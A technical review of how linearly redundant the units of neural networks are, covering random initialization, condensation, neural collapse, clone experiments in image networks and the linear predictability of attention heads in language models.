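The general formulas in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) give the same coefficients.

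The linear and quadratic terms of all units in the layer are combinations of the same limited set of functions of the input. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives an expansion in which a unit's linear term depends on its weights and its quadratic term depends on the products of pairs of weights. Every linear term is therefore a weighted sum of the d inputs, and every quadratic term is a weighted sum of the d centered squares x_i² − 1 and the d(d − 1)/2 products x_i·x_j.

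Ten inputs give 10 linear and 55 quadratic directions, which together account for 96.7% of the variance of every unit, however many units there are. PCA captures at least as much of the total variance with the same number of directions, so the 5% rule keeps at most 65 components. In a layer of 512 units, the rule counts at least 447 as redundant before any training. With enough data, the other 511 units would also predict each unit with an R² of at least about 0.97, so the redundancy is not an artefact of the rule.

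Inputs of fixed length have one fewer quadratic direction, because the squares of their coordinates add up to a constant. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) gives the number of quadratic directions on a sphere as (d − 1)(d + 2)/2, which is 54 for 10 inputs. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) extends the pattern to high-dimensional Gaussian, spherical and binary inputs. For any tolerance, the terms up to some degree k hold all but that fraction of the variance, and the number of directions they span grows in proportion to d^k. The count therefore stays small only if d is small. With 31 or more Gaussian inputs, the linear and quadratic directions already outnumber the units in a layer of 512.

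Biases change the shares considerably. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) shows that a ReLU with a strongly negative bias correlates less with low-degree Hermite polynomials. The table applies the expansion to ReLU(z + b), with weight vectors of length 1.

| Bias b | Linear share | Quadratic share | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9.1% | 25.6% | 34.7% |
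| −1 | 36.8% | 42.8% | 79.6% |
| 0 | 73.3% | 23.3% | 96.7% |
| +1 | 94.2% | 3.9% | 98.1% |
| +2 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

A unit with a bias of +2 is active on about 98% of inputs, so it is almost linear, like the always-active units above. A unit with a bias of −2 responds to only about 2% of inputs, and linear and quadratic terms describe it poorly. Units in deeper layers shift in a similar way even without biases, because the ReLU activations they receive have positive means. Random weights on those activations raise some units' average pre-activations and lower others'.

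### Are untrained units uncorrelated?

Casper and colleagues reach a different conclusion about untrained networks. In an appendix, they argue that the units are uncorrelated on a large dataset because the initial weights are independent random draws. If so, doubling the width would double the number of redundant units.

Two random ReLU units with the same 10 Gaussian inputs are usually correlated. Over many draws of the weights, the root mean square of their correlation is about 0.24, because random directions in 10 dimensions are often far from perpendicular. The mean is only about 0.02 because positive and negative correlations cancel, but R² and the eigenvalues depend on the squares of the correlations, which don't cancel. A layer of 512 such units has a participation ratio of about 17.5, while uncorrelated units of equal variance would give 512.

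The argument works much better with 10,000 Gaussian inputs, because random weight vectors are then nearly perpendicular and the typical correlation between two units is only 0.007. With unlimited data, the 5% rule would count roughly 35 of 512 units as redundant, most of them only because of the tolerance.

Units can have low pairwise correlations and still be far from linearly independent. With 100 inputs, the typical correlation between two units is about 0.07, but 512 units share only 100 linear directions, so the other units would together predict each one with an R² of roughly two thirds. That is too low to count as linear dependence at a 5% tolerance, but the units are still clearly related. For the units to be close to linearly independent, the inputs need many more dimensions than the layer has units.

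Units also tend to be more correlated when the inputs' variance is concentrated in a few dimensions. For random weights, the typical correlation between two pre-activations is about one divided by the square root of the inputs' participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the variance is spread over. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the participation ratio of such images is far below 3,072. Untrained units that receive them can therefore be strongly correlated.

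The synthetic experiments of Casper and colleagues use either 10 or 10,000 Gaussian inputs. With 10 inputs, the 5% rule keeps at most 65 components. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 would raise the redundant count from about 200 to about 455 before training, a factor of 2.3. Random weights alone therefore produce the more than twofold increase that Casper and colleagues take as a sign that training limits the network's complexity. A fair test would subtract the redundant count for an untrained network of the same width.

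### Units that converge on the same feature

Training can create near-duplicate units that random weights would not. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, use "condensation" for the tendency of units in a layer to form groups with similar outputs. Within a group of ReLU units whose incoming weights and biases point in the same direction, all but one are redundant. Tanh units that share a direction have only approximately proportional activations, unless their weights also have the same length.

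The overview explains condensation by a symmetry. Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change the network's output, so all the units follow the same equation during training. If that equation has fewer stable directions than there are units, some units must end up sharing a direction. The effect is clearest when the initial weights are very small. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, and early in training tanh units settle into a single pair of opposite directions. Units with the activation function x·tanh(x) settle into two such pairs.

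As training continues, the groups split and the network can fit more complicated functions. The overview cites a study in which this splitting makes an effective rank of the units rise in steps. Linear dependence in such networks is therefore greatest early in training and then falls.

With large initial weights, a very wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move relative to their starting size. The units then keep roughly the same linear dependence they had before training, and condensation does not occur unless something else causes it. Two common techniques can cause it.

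One cause is dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step. The remaining units have to compensate, which favours units that can stand in for one another. In *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), a tanh network was trained to imitate a single tanh unit with 10 inputs. Its units ended up in only two orientations with dropout, but did not cluster this way without it. The units of ResNet-18, an image network, also had fewer distinct directions when it was trained with dropout. But that count treats two units as the same if the cosine of the angle between their weights exceeds 0.95. For zero-bias ReLU units on Gaussian inputs, a cosine of 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.93 and an R² of only 0.87, so neither unit would be redundant within 5% given only the other.

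The other technique is weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analyse it in a two-layer ReLU network with one input and large initial weights. They describe three stages:

1. The network quickly fits the data, while the units' directions stay widely spread. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so a small error remains.
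2. The units shrink. The remaining error grows and pulls more strongly on their directions. A unit turns towards a direction in which its activation would best offset the error, and for n training inputs there are at most 4n candidates.
3. Once the units' sizes have nearly settled, their directions close in on a few of those candidates.

In the main experiment, 200 units learned from four data points. The training error reached its minimum at epoch 447, but the units' sizes settled only around epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 their directions had formed tight groups. The experiment is tiny, and the proofs assume, among other things, that no unit switches on or off for any training input during part of the process. In the same paper, a small transformer's attention weights aligned similarly under strong weight decay, although those are not the hidden units of a feed-forward block.

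Duplicate units also create points where training can stall. Splitting a unit into two copies with the same incoming weights, and dividing its outgoing weights between them, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the gradient of the error was zero before the split, it stays zero afterwards. Every zero-gradient point of a narrower network therefore also exists in a wider one, with some units duplicated. This makes condensed states possible stopping points for training, but does not show that training will reach one.

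Direct evidence from image networks is mostly visual. The overview describes a single convolutional layer of 32 feature maps trained on handwritten digits, starting from weights around 10⁻⁸ in size. After training, the feature maps fall into groups with nearly equal or opposite activations, and the groups are clearer in the activations than in the weights. A standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet shows grouping in its last convolutional layer but much less in its first. These results are maps of cosine similarity, so they don't give an R² or a number of removable units. The overview warns against expecting extreme condensation in every network and notes that merging only partly condensed units can harm performance.

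### Neural collapse

A classification network can also develop strong linear dependence in its last hidden layer without any two units becoming alike. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) study networks that continue training after they classify essentially every training image correctly. The last-layer activations of images in the same class converge on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and separated by equal angles, a pattern the researchers call a simplex.

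When this collapse is complete, the activation matrix for C classes has only C distinct rows, so its rank is at most C. Subtracting the overall mean lowers this limit to C − 1, because the differences between the class means and the overall mean sum to zero when weighted by class size. At least 503 of 512 units are then redundant with 10 classes, and at least 1,049 of 2,048 units with 1,000 classes.

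If the classes are equally common and the simplex is perfect, all C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio and the eigenvalue version of the effective rank both equal C − 1. Neural collapse is therefore easy to recognize in a spectrum, but it does not imply that units are duplicates. In the 10-class example, the 512 columns of centered activations all lie in a nine-dimensional space, but they can point in many different directions within it. Xu, Lin and colleagues, who study the alignment of individual units, also distinguish it from collapse and low rank.

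Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three types of image network and seven datasets, and found that the within-class variation shrank and the class means approached a simplex. But training only approaches complete collapse, so the leftover variation within classes usually keeps the exact rank well above C − 1. If that variation makes up at most 5% of the total variance, the 5% rule still keeps no more than C − 1 components.

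The measurements also come from training images. On new images, activations can vary more within each class and a network makes some mistakes, so a layer may be less redundant on a test set than on the training set.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracks collapse across layers and training checkpoints and reports an unexpected surge of class-selective dead units late in training. A unit that is inactive for one class but active for others is not dead on the whole dataset, so this inactivity alone does not lower the layer's rank.

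Collapse is a less likely cause of redundancy in language models. The requirements for collapse listed in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) include that very similar internal representations should belong to the same class, and that training should continue past zero error. In next-token prediction, each possible token is a class, and a model cannot reach zero error when the same text has several correct continuations. Also, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a last layer of 4,096 units, the limit of C − 1 directions is far above the layer's width, so even complete collapse would not force any unit to be redundant.

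## Redundancy in image networks: width, initialization and data

Random weights, condensation and neural collapse can all make units linearly dependent, but the amount of redundancy in trained networks has to be measured. The broadest measurements for image networks come from Casper and colleagues, who trained five kinds of network at several widths. Their study and the main follow-up work, all from before 2025, cover fully connected and convolutional networks but not vision transformers, which many newer image models use.

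### The networks and the gain

| Network | Data | Units per layer at standard width | Trained copies per width |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (reduced version) | CIFAR-10 | 96 and 256 feature maps, then 384 and 192 fully connected units | 3 |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 16 to 128 feature maps | 3 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 64 to 256 feature maps | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Varies by module | 1 |
| One hidden layer | Synthetic | 128 units | 3 |

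Casper and colleagues multiplied the number of units in every layer by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 or 4. Inception-v3 was too large for their hardware at the two largest widths, so they also trained versions in which only the width of one layer, which normally has 288 feature maps, varied over the full range. Each input in the synthetic data consists of 10 or 10,000 independent Gaussian numbers, and a small random network assigns it one of two labels. They trained the networks on 1,000 examples. In all five cases, the wider networks were at least as accurate as the narrower ones.

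The study counts redundant units with PCA at a 5% tolerance. It then summarizes each network by its gain g, the average factor by which the redundant count grows when the width doubles. Suppose a layer of m units has R redundant ones. After the width doubles, gR of the 2m units are redundant, and the number of non-redundant units is

2m − gR = 2(m − R) − (g − 2)R.

A gain above 2 therefore means only that the number of non-redundant units less than doubles. That number can still nearly double. With a gain of 2.2, a layer of 100 units with 10 redundant ones becomes a layer of 200 with 22, so the non-redundant count rises from 90 to 178. If the original layer has 80 redundant units, the wider one has 176, and the non-redundant count rises only from 20 to 24.

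The gain is also limited, because the number of redundant units cannot exceed the layer's width. If 80% of the narrow layer's units are redundant, the gain cannot exceed 2.5, and at 95% the limit is about 2.1. A low gain can therefore mean either that redundancy hardly grows with width or that the narrow network was already almost entirely redundant.

### Width and depth

Casper and colleagues report a redundancy gain above 2 for every network except Inception-v3. Their ImageNet plots show the lowest and highest gain in each group of curves.

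| ImageNet measurement | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant units, whole networks | 1.79 | 2.20 |
| Redundant units, parts of ResNet18 | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| Prunable units, whole networks | 3.15 | 3.86 |
| Prunable units, parts of ResNet18 | 3.06 | 4.08 |

Since Inception-v3 is the only exception, the gain of 1.79 belongs to one of its two versions, and the gain of ResNet18 lies between 2 and 2.20. Over four doublings of width, a gain of 2.20 per doubling would multiply the redundant count by 23 while the width grew 16-fold, so the redundant share would grow by almost half. With a gain of 1.79, the redundant share would shrink by about 10% at each doubling.

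These gains are all close to 2, the value that Casper and colleagues expect for untrained networks. Random weights on low-dimensional inputs can produce a factor of 2.3, so the ImageNet results don't show that training added any redundancy.

The number of prunable units grew much faster. To measure it, Casper and colleagues set randomly chosen units to zero and counted how many they could remove before more than 20% of the predicted labels changed. On ImageNet, widening a network mostly made it more robust to these deletions, while the share of redundant units changed little.

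Redundancy gains varied from layer to layer, with no consistent relation to depth. At least one part of ResNet18 had a gain below 2, even though the whole network's gain was above 2. Widening only one layer of Inception-v3 increased the number of redundant units in that layer but not in the others.

The number of non-redundant units also grew with width in every network, though only slightly in some of those trained on synthetic data. Therefore, no network reached a width beyond which all added units were redundant.

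### Opposite effects of initialization

Casper and colleagues compared three standard rules for setting the variance of the initial weights in AlexNets without explicit regularization. He initialization uses a variance of 2/n_in, where n_in is the number of weights into each unit. LeCun initialization uses 1/n_in. Glorot initialization uses 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_out is the number of weights leaving each unit of the previous layer. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer at standard width, n_in is 2,400 and n_out is 6,400, so the He variance is 3.7 times the Glorot variance.

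With the smaller Glorot variance, widening the network made it much more robust to random deletions, while correlations between units in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With He initialization, the correlations rose much more and the network developed more redundant units, but its robustness improved less. Drawing the initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian gave similar results, so the variance seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution.

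Casper and colleagues describe a construction that makes a network more redundant without making it much more prunable. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of 1. Replacing it with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are 10.5 and −9.5 leaves the output the same. Each copy is redundant, but setting the first to zero changes the total weight from 1 to −9.5. The construction shows that such networks can exist, but not that the He-initialized AlexNets worked this way.

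In networks with 10,000 inputs trained on synthetic data, the initial variance had the opposite effect, and the smallest initial weights produced the most redundancy. With 10 inputs, the initial variance made little difference.

One possible explanation is that an untrained AlexNet is already quite redundant on images, and large initial weights preserve that redundancy. With 10,000 independent inputs, there is little initial redundancy to preserve, so redundancy has to come from training, where small initial weights favour condensation. With 10 inputs, a wide layer starts out highly redundant whatever the variance of its initial weights.

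Casper and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not clearly account for why correlations rose with width in the He-initialized AlexNets. Counting redundant units in the same networks before and after training would test the explanation directly.

### Optimizer, regularization and learning rate

Casper and colleagues compared three optimizers on the synthetic-data networks with 10,000 inputs: plain stochastic gradient descent, the same method with momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), and Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight). Plain gradient descent produced the most redundancy, while the number of prunable units hardly depended on the optimizer. The researchers describe their results as consistent across optimizers, but this applies to the growth with width, not to the amount of redundancy.

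In AlexNet, explicit regularization had only a modest effect on how redundant units increased with width. Casper and colleagues tried data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), dropout and weight decay, separately and together. Training ResNet18 past convergence also made little difference.

Learning rate and batch size had no visible effect in ResNet18, ResNet56 or AlexNet in an experiment that multiplied both by the same factor, from 1/4 to 4. A larger learning rate strengthens the random fluctuations of training and a larger batch weakens them, so the two changes partly cancel. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when only the learning rate changes.

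### Random labels and unstructured data

To test whether redundancy reflects a network's discovery of simple patterns in images, Casper and colleagues randomly labeled the CIFAR-10 training images, which left no patterns linking images to labels. AlexNets and ResNet56s of at least standard width memorized at least 99% of the labels. Redundant units still more than doubled when the width doubled, except that prunable units in ResNet56 less than doubled.

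A network trained on random labels cannot learn to predict the labels of new images, so the result rules out using a high redundancy gain as evidence that a network generalizes. However, the images kept their structure, and correlated inputs can make units linearly dependent whatever the labels are.

The inputs in the synthetic experiments are uncorrelated, so they lack that structure. Redundancy gains were still above 2, though smaller than in most of the other experiments. The evidence is also weakest for these networks, because untrained networks with 10 inputs can reach similar gains, and with only 1,000 test inputs the PCA count can inflate the gain of a wide layer.

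### Random groups that perform like whole networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied only the last hidden layer. They chose a random group of its units, set all the others to zero, and measured the network's test error without readjusting any weights. They repeated this for 500 random groups of each size.

Doimo and colleagues compared the groups with whole networks trained at smaller widths. Above a critical size, a group of w units from a wide network had about the same test error as a separately trained network whose last hidden layer had w units. They call a group of at least this size a clone. Almost any random choice of enough units from the layer forms a clone, so clones are not fixed clusters.

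Error also fell as the group size w grew. Doimo and colleagues estimated how much error would disappear at unlimited width by subtracting the error of an ensemble, which combined the predictions of the widest networks (20 of them in most experiments). Above the critical size, this difference was roughly proportional to 1/√w, so quadrupling the group size halved it. They attribute this to averaging, because if several groups carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging n of them divides the typical size of the noise by √n.

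The 1/√w pattern is weak evidence by itself, because the error need not be proportional to the size of the noise. Doimo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which error on one of the same tasks fell in proportion to 1/w, without weight decay, momentum or data augmentation. They therefore also tested the layer's activations directly.

They used ridge regression to predict the whole layer from a random group of its units. If the groups differ only by independent noise, R² should approach 1 well before the group includes the whole layer, and the residuals should be uncorrelated.

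| Network and task | Width of last hidden layer | Group size up to which R² rises steeply | Group size that fits the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, odd or even digits | 512 | About 6 | About 50 |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 20 | About 100 |
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 60 | About 200 |

The Wide ResNets are convolutional networks related to ResNet56, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. In all three networks, R² was close to 1 at the critical size, and the average correlation between residuals had fallen almost to zero. If a group of 100 units reached an R² of at least 0.95, at least 412 of the 512 units in the CIFAR-10 network would be redundant by the PCA count.

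The critical size depends on the criterion. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Doimo and colleagues give about 100 units in one place and 64 in another. For DenseNet40, a different convolutional network trained on the same images, the estimates range from 170 to 350. Doimo and colleagues infer the number of clones by dividing the layer's width by the critical size, so by definition it grows in proportion to width if the critical size stays the same.

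Doimo and colleagues give exact R² values for an additional experiment, in which they widened the earlier layers of a DenseNet40 but kept its last hidden layer at 128 units. A random group of 16 of those units had a training error below 0.5% and predicted the whole layer with an R² of 0.912. With 32 units, R² was 0.98. These values include the group's own units, which it predicts perfectly. Without them, the average R² is about 0.90 with 16 units and 0.97 with 32, if all units have equal variance. A group can therefore classify the training images almost perfectly without predicting the other units well enough for them to be redundant within 5%.

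Neural collapse may explain part of these results. After complete collapse with 10 classes, almost any nine units would be enough to predict all the others on the training images. Collapse also develops when training continues past zero error, which Doimo and colleagues find necessary for clones to form. But collapse alone does not imply that the residuals are uncorrelated.

### When clones do not form

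Clones appeared late in training. In the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlations between residuals fell until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, the training error of random groups of units kept falling, reaching zero for groups of 128 and 256 and levelling off at about 0.5% for groups of 64. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's 2022 thesis, reports that the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9% after its training error reached zero, and from 19.4% to 17.6% in a similar experiment on CIFAR-100.

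Doimo and colleagues found no clones on ImageNet. They trained versions of ResNet50 with up to 8,192 units in the last hidden layer, four times the usual number. The widest version still misclassified about 8% of the training images. As the group size w increased, the error fell faster than 1/√w. The correlations between residuals did not decrease during training, and even a group of 4,096 units did not capture all the relevant variation in the layer.

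When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last hidden layer of a narrow Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, its test error stayed roughly constant. But widening the earlier layers of the DenseNet40 with 128 units in its last hidden layer did reduce the error. The formation of clones therefore seems to depend on the width of the whole network.

The 2021 abstract mentions only zero training error as a condition. The abstract of *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (NeurIPS 2022) adds that training must be regularized, and Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2023) repeat this in the journal version. The body of the 2021 paper already includes the regularization condition, so the later abstracts do not report a change in the findings.

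The evidence for this condition comes from two networks, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet40, trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. In both, the 1/√w pattern disappeared and the correlations between residuals stayed high throughout training. The experiments removed only weight decay, so they do not show whether another form of regularization could replace it.

### Redundant layers without clones

Casper and colleagues found redundancy in AlexNets without explicit regularization and in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues measured a different property, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict these. The random-label results are easier to reconcile because those networks had almost reached zero training error.

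The PCA count requires only that a few directions carry 95% of a layer's variance, whereas clones must also have uncorrelated residuals. Suppose all 512 units of a layer are weighted sums of 220 independent signals, of which 20 strong ones carry 96% of the variance. The PCA count is then at least 492 redundant units. But a group of 100 units cannot recover all 220 signals. The residuals of the other 412 units are mixtures of what the group cannot recover, so many of them must be correlated, and the groups are not clones even though the layer is highly redundant.

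Clones must also keep working when all other units are set to zero, which tests whether those other units can be pruned together. A layer with pairs of copies weighted 10.5 and −9.5 would fail this test, even though half its units are redundant. The He-initialized AlexNets might fail it too, because they have many redundant units but relatively few prunable ones.

The two ImageNet results also come from different networks and cover different layers. Casper and colleagues average over all of a network's layers, while Doimo and colleagues use only the last hidden layer. In the convolutional networks, that layer contains the average of each feature map over all its positions.

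These differences are enough to explain the apparent conflict, but definitions may not be the whole explanation. For the networks without weight decay, Doimo and colleagues report test errors and correlations between residuals, not the R² of the reconstruction, so those networks could still have many redundant units within 5%. Applying the PCA count to them would settle the question.

Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-redundant units kept growing with width in every network, including the widest. If added units only formed more clones, that number would have stopped growing once a layer was wide enough. The clone account may therefore describe only the last hidden layers of networks that fit their training data completely.

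### Near-duplicate filters

In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller counted units with similar incoming weights. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 100, 500 or 1,000 units in the first layer, using 100 random initializations at each width. They linked two units if the cosine similarity of their weight vectors was at least 0.9, then treated each set of linked units as one group.

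| Units in first layer | Groups, no dropout | Surplus units, no dropout | Groups, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 9 | 95 |
| 500 | 277 | 223 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 644 | 368 |

The surplus is the number of units minus the number of groups. When the width doubles from 500 to 1,000, the surplus grows by a factor of 2.9, while the number of groups grows by a factor of 1.3. The surplus units must come from training, because two random weight vectors with 3,072 entries would almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.9.

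The surplus is not a count of linearly redundant units. For two ReLU units with zero bias and independent Gaussian inputs, a cosine of 0.9 gives an R² of only 0.75. Two units in a group can also be less similar than the threshold, because they may be linked only through a third. But the method misses units that are weighted sums of several dissimilar ones.

This limitation matters in convolutional networks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found few near-duplicates in the first layer of a small convolutional network and none in its later layers. In preliminary tests on a version of AlexNet, the third and fourth layers had few similar filters even at a cosine threshold of 0.3. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found many redundant units in their smaller AlexNets. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that redundancy in convolutional layers comes mainly from combinations of units rather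 than from copies.

In a fully connected network with 500 first-layer units, groups of similar weight vectors formed during the first sharp drop in training error, and the vectors then gradually became more distinct. This sequence matches the early condensation and later splitting seen in small networks. Dropout had a weaker effect than condensation experiments would suggest. It slightly reduced the number of near-duplicates at most settings, although it had made units cluster in a small tanh network.

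### Variation between random seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. RoyChowdhury and colleagues used by far the most seeds, but they report one group count for each setting, without the spread across the 100 initializations. Their results therefore show that width has a strong effect, but not how much networks of the same width differ.

Casper and colleagues give standard deviations over three independently trained networks for CIFAR-10 and the synthetic data. Many of the error bars are too small to see, though the logarithmic scale of the plots makes moderate differences hard to notice. Such differences affect the gains less than the counts. If the redundant count of the widest network were 10% too high, the gain averaged over four doublings would be about 2.4% too high, for example 2.05 instead of 2.00.

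For ImageNet, the error bars on redundancy come only from repeated samples of activations from the same trained networks, so they do not measure how much the count would vary with the training seed. The gains of 1.79 for one Inception-v3 version and at most 2.20 for ResNet18 could therefore reflect chance differences between training runs as well as network design.

Doimo and colleagues drew 500 random groups of units at each size from one trained network, so the differences among groups measure variation within that network. They averaged test accuracy over four training runs and used ensembles of up to 20 networks to estimate the error at unlimited width, but their main tests for clones used a single network for each task. Similar results on three tasks and several architectures make it unlikely that the clones were an accident of one random seed, but the exact critical sizes are less certain.

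## Redundancy in language models

Researchers have measured linear redundancy directly less often in language models than in image networks. They have tested whole attention heads by regression, but for the wide feed-forward layers, which can hold two thirds of a model's parameters, they have mostly published effective ranks.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and carries it through all the layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to the stream. *Transforming Rank* (2026) writes a feed-forward block as

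h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + W_down σ(W_up Norm(h_{ℓ−1})),

where h is the residual stream, Norm rescales it and σ is the nonlinear function. The feed-forward units are the coordinates of σ(W_up Norm(h_{ℓ−1})). Their outgoing weights are in W_down, which an engineer would rewrite after removing a redundant unit. Many recent models use a gated version, in which each unit's activation is the product of a nonlinear function of one weighted sum and a second weighted sum.

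An attention head multiplies the rescaled stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 128 numbers in Llama-3.1 8B. It multiplies the current token's query by the keys of that token and earlier ones to set a weight for each token, then outputs the weighted sum of their values. The three matrices act on the stream with no nonlinearity in between, so all the keys in a layer are linear functions of the same 4,096 numbers.

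### Clustering the coordinates of BERT and XLNet

In an early study, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi and colleagues examined the residual streams of BERT (2018) and XLNet (2019). They counted each coordinate of each layer's output as a neuron, rather than each feed-forward unit, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons per model. They clustered the neurons by pairwise correlation over about 44,000 tokens, kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons. Average accuracy over 11 tasks stayed the same after they removed 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet.

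These percentages are much higher than the share of neurons that the clustering shows to be linearly redundant. At the setting used, clusters could merge when the average absolute correlation between their neurons was only about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of a neuron's variance. Pairwise correlation can also miss neurons that can be predicted only from a combination of others. The result shows that a small sample of neurons carries enough information for these tasks, which is a weaker requirement than reconstructing the other neurons.

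For each task, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons by usefulness and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97% of the full set's performance. BERT needed 750 neurons to divide sentences into phrases, 290 to tag parts of speech and only 10 to recognise duplicate questions. The abstract's claim that at least 92% of neurons can be removed follows from the largest of these sets. Many of the removed neurons may be irrelevant to the task rather than predictable from the kept ones, and the researchers deliberately count both kinds as redundant.

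With a stricter clustering threshold, about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. The residual stream probably accounts for much of this, since each block adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

### Predicting one head from others

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression to predict each head's key, query and value vectors from the corresponding vectors of one other head in the same layer or an earlier one. The main analysis used 150 random sequences of web text, about 30,000 tokens in total, run through Llama-3.1 8B and two other models. Each regression predicts all 128 numbers in the target vector from all 128 in the reference vector, so each pair of heads has its own 128 × 128 matrix of coefficients.

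For regressions on several reference heads, the heads with the highest R² in the single-head regressions were chosen and fitted jointly. For the keys of Llama-3.1 8B, mean R² was 0.71 with three reference heads and 0.76 with five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, median R² with five heads was about 0.85. Predictability was highest in the early layers of this model and declined in the deeper ones.

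The figures for single reference heads are less consistent. One passage gives a median R² of 0.57 for Llama keys, with 75% of pairs above 0.5, while another gives a median of about 0.50. An appendix lists means of 0.25 to 0.29 without naming the model.

Even the higher figures fall well short of redundancy within 5%, since a mean R² of 0.76 leaves 24% of the variance unexplained. The reference heads can also come from earlier layers, so the regressions don't measure redundancy within a layer alone. But five heads are a small share of the available predictors, and using all the other heads in a layer could give a higher R².

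### Aligned heads or concentrated inputs

In a randomly initialized Llama-3.1 8B, the average R² between pairs of heads was below 0.05, and fewer than 5% of pairs exceeded 0.10. The paper concludes that training creates the linear structure by aligning the heads' weight matrices. For single reference heads, the control supports the claim that training creates the structure. It does not establish that weight alignment is the cause, because training also changes the inputs to those matrices.

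When inputs are isotropic, meaning their variance is equal in every direction, a random head with k = 128 outputs captures 128 of the m = 4,096 input directions. Its expected R² in predicting another random head is therefore 128/4,096 ≈ 0.03. With five heads as predictors, the expected R² is 5 × 128/4,096 ≈ 0.16. The paper's theorem, which assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs, states that the squared error is at least k(m − k)/2 with high probability. Since the total variance is about km, this bound only excludes an R² above roughly 0.52. The exact expectation of 0.03 is much closer to the R² observed in the untrained network.

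Trained inputs need not be isotropic. If their variance is concentrated in a few directions, random heads will capture many of the same signals and predict one another well. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, and let n be the total number of outputs of the reference heads. A standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the unexplained variance as n·κ, where κ solves

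Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n.

If all the eigenvalues are 1, this gives κ = m/n − 1 and R² = n/m, as above. The last column of the table instead uses eigenvalues that decrease as 1/i^1.1, with the exponent chosen to match the result for five heads.

| Reference heads | Measured R², Llama keys | Random heads, isotropic inputs | Random heads, concentrated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 (medians) | 0.03 | 0.55 |
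| 3 | 0.71 (mean) | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.76 (mean) | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Random heads could therefore produce all three results without any alignment, if the inputs had such a spectrum. *DOTResize* (2025) provides limited evidence on whether they do. It counted the directions that carry 99% of the variance in the residual streams of Llama-3.1 8B and the similarly sized Mistral-7B. Mistral needed far fewer directions in many early layers, so the concentration of variance differs between models with the same stream width. But the measurements came from networks undergoing compression, and the count at a 99% threshold does not determine the whole spectrum.

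A direct test would pass the trained inputs through random matrices of the same size as the key matrices and repeat the regressions. An R² near 0.76 would mean that the inputs explain the result, while one much closer to 0.16 would mean that training had aligned the heads. The random-initialization control can't separate these explanations because it replaces both the trained weights and the trained inputs.

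Some evidence for alignment comes from the weights alone. The researchers tracked OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. To measure the overlap between heads in a layer, they added up the ranks of the heads' weight matrices and subtracted the rank of those matrices placed side by side. If two heads have 128 independent columns each but share five directions, the overlap is 256 − 251 = 5. At the earliest checkpoint, after 100 steps, each layer's overlap was below 5 for keys, queries and values. It then grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, and stayed nearly flat for values.

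This growth cannot come from the inputs, because the measure does not use them. But computed ranks depend on a numerical cutoff, and the overlap measures how many directions a layer's heads share, not how much variance those directions carry. By contrast, the values' predictability probably comes mainly from the inputs, since the paper describes the values as linearly predictable but their matrices hardly overlap.

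Predictability within layers rose steadily across the OLMo-2 checkpoints, while predictability between layers peaked early and then declined. At initialization, nearly all heads had their best predictor in another layer. This is close to what chance would produce, since a head in the 16th layer has candidate predictors in 15 earlier layers as well as its own. By 50,000 to 100,000 steps, most heads had their best predictor in their own layer, which chance would not explain.

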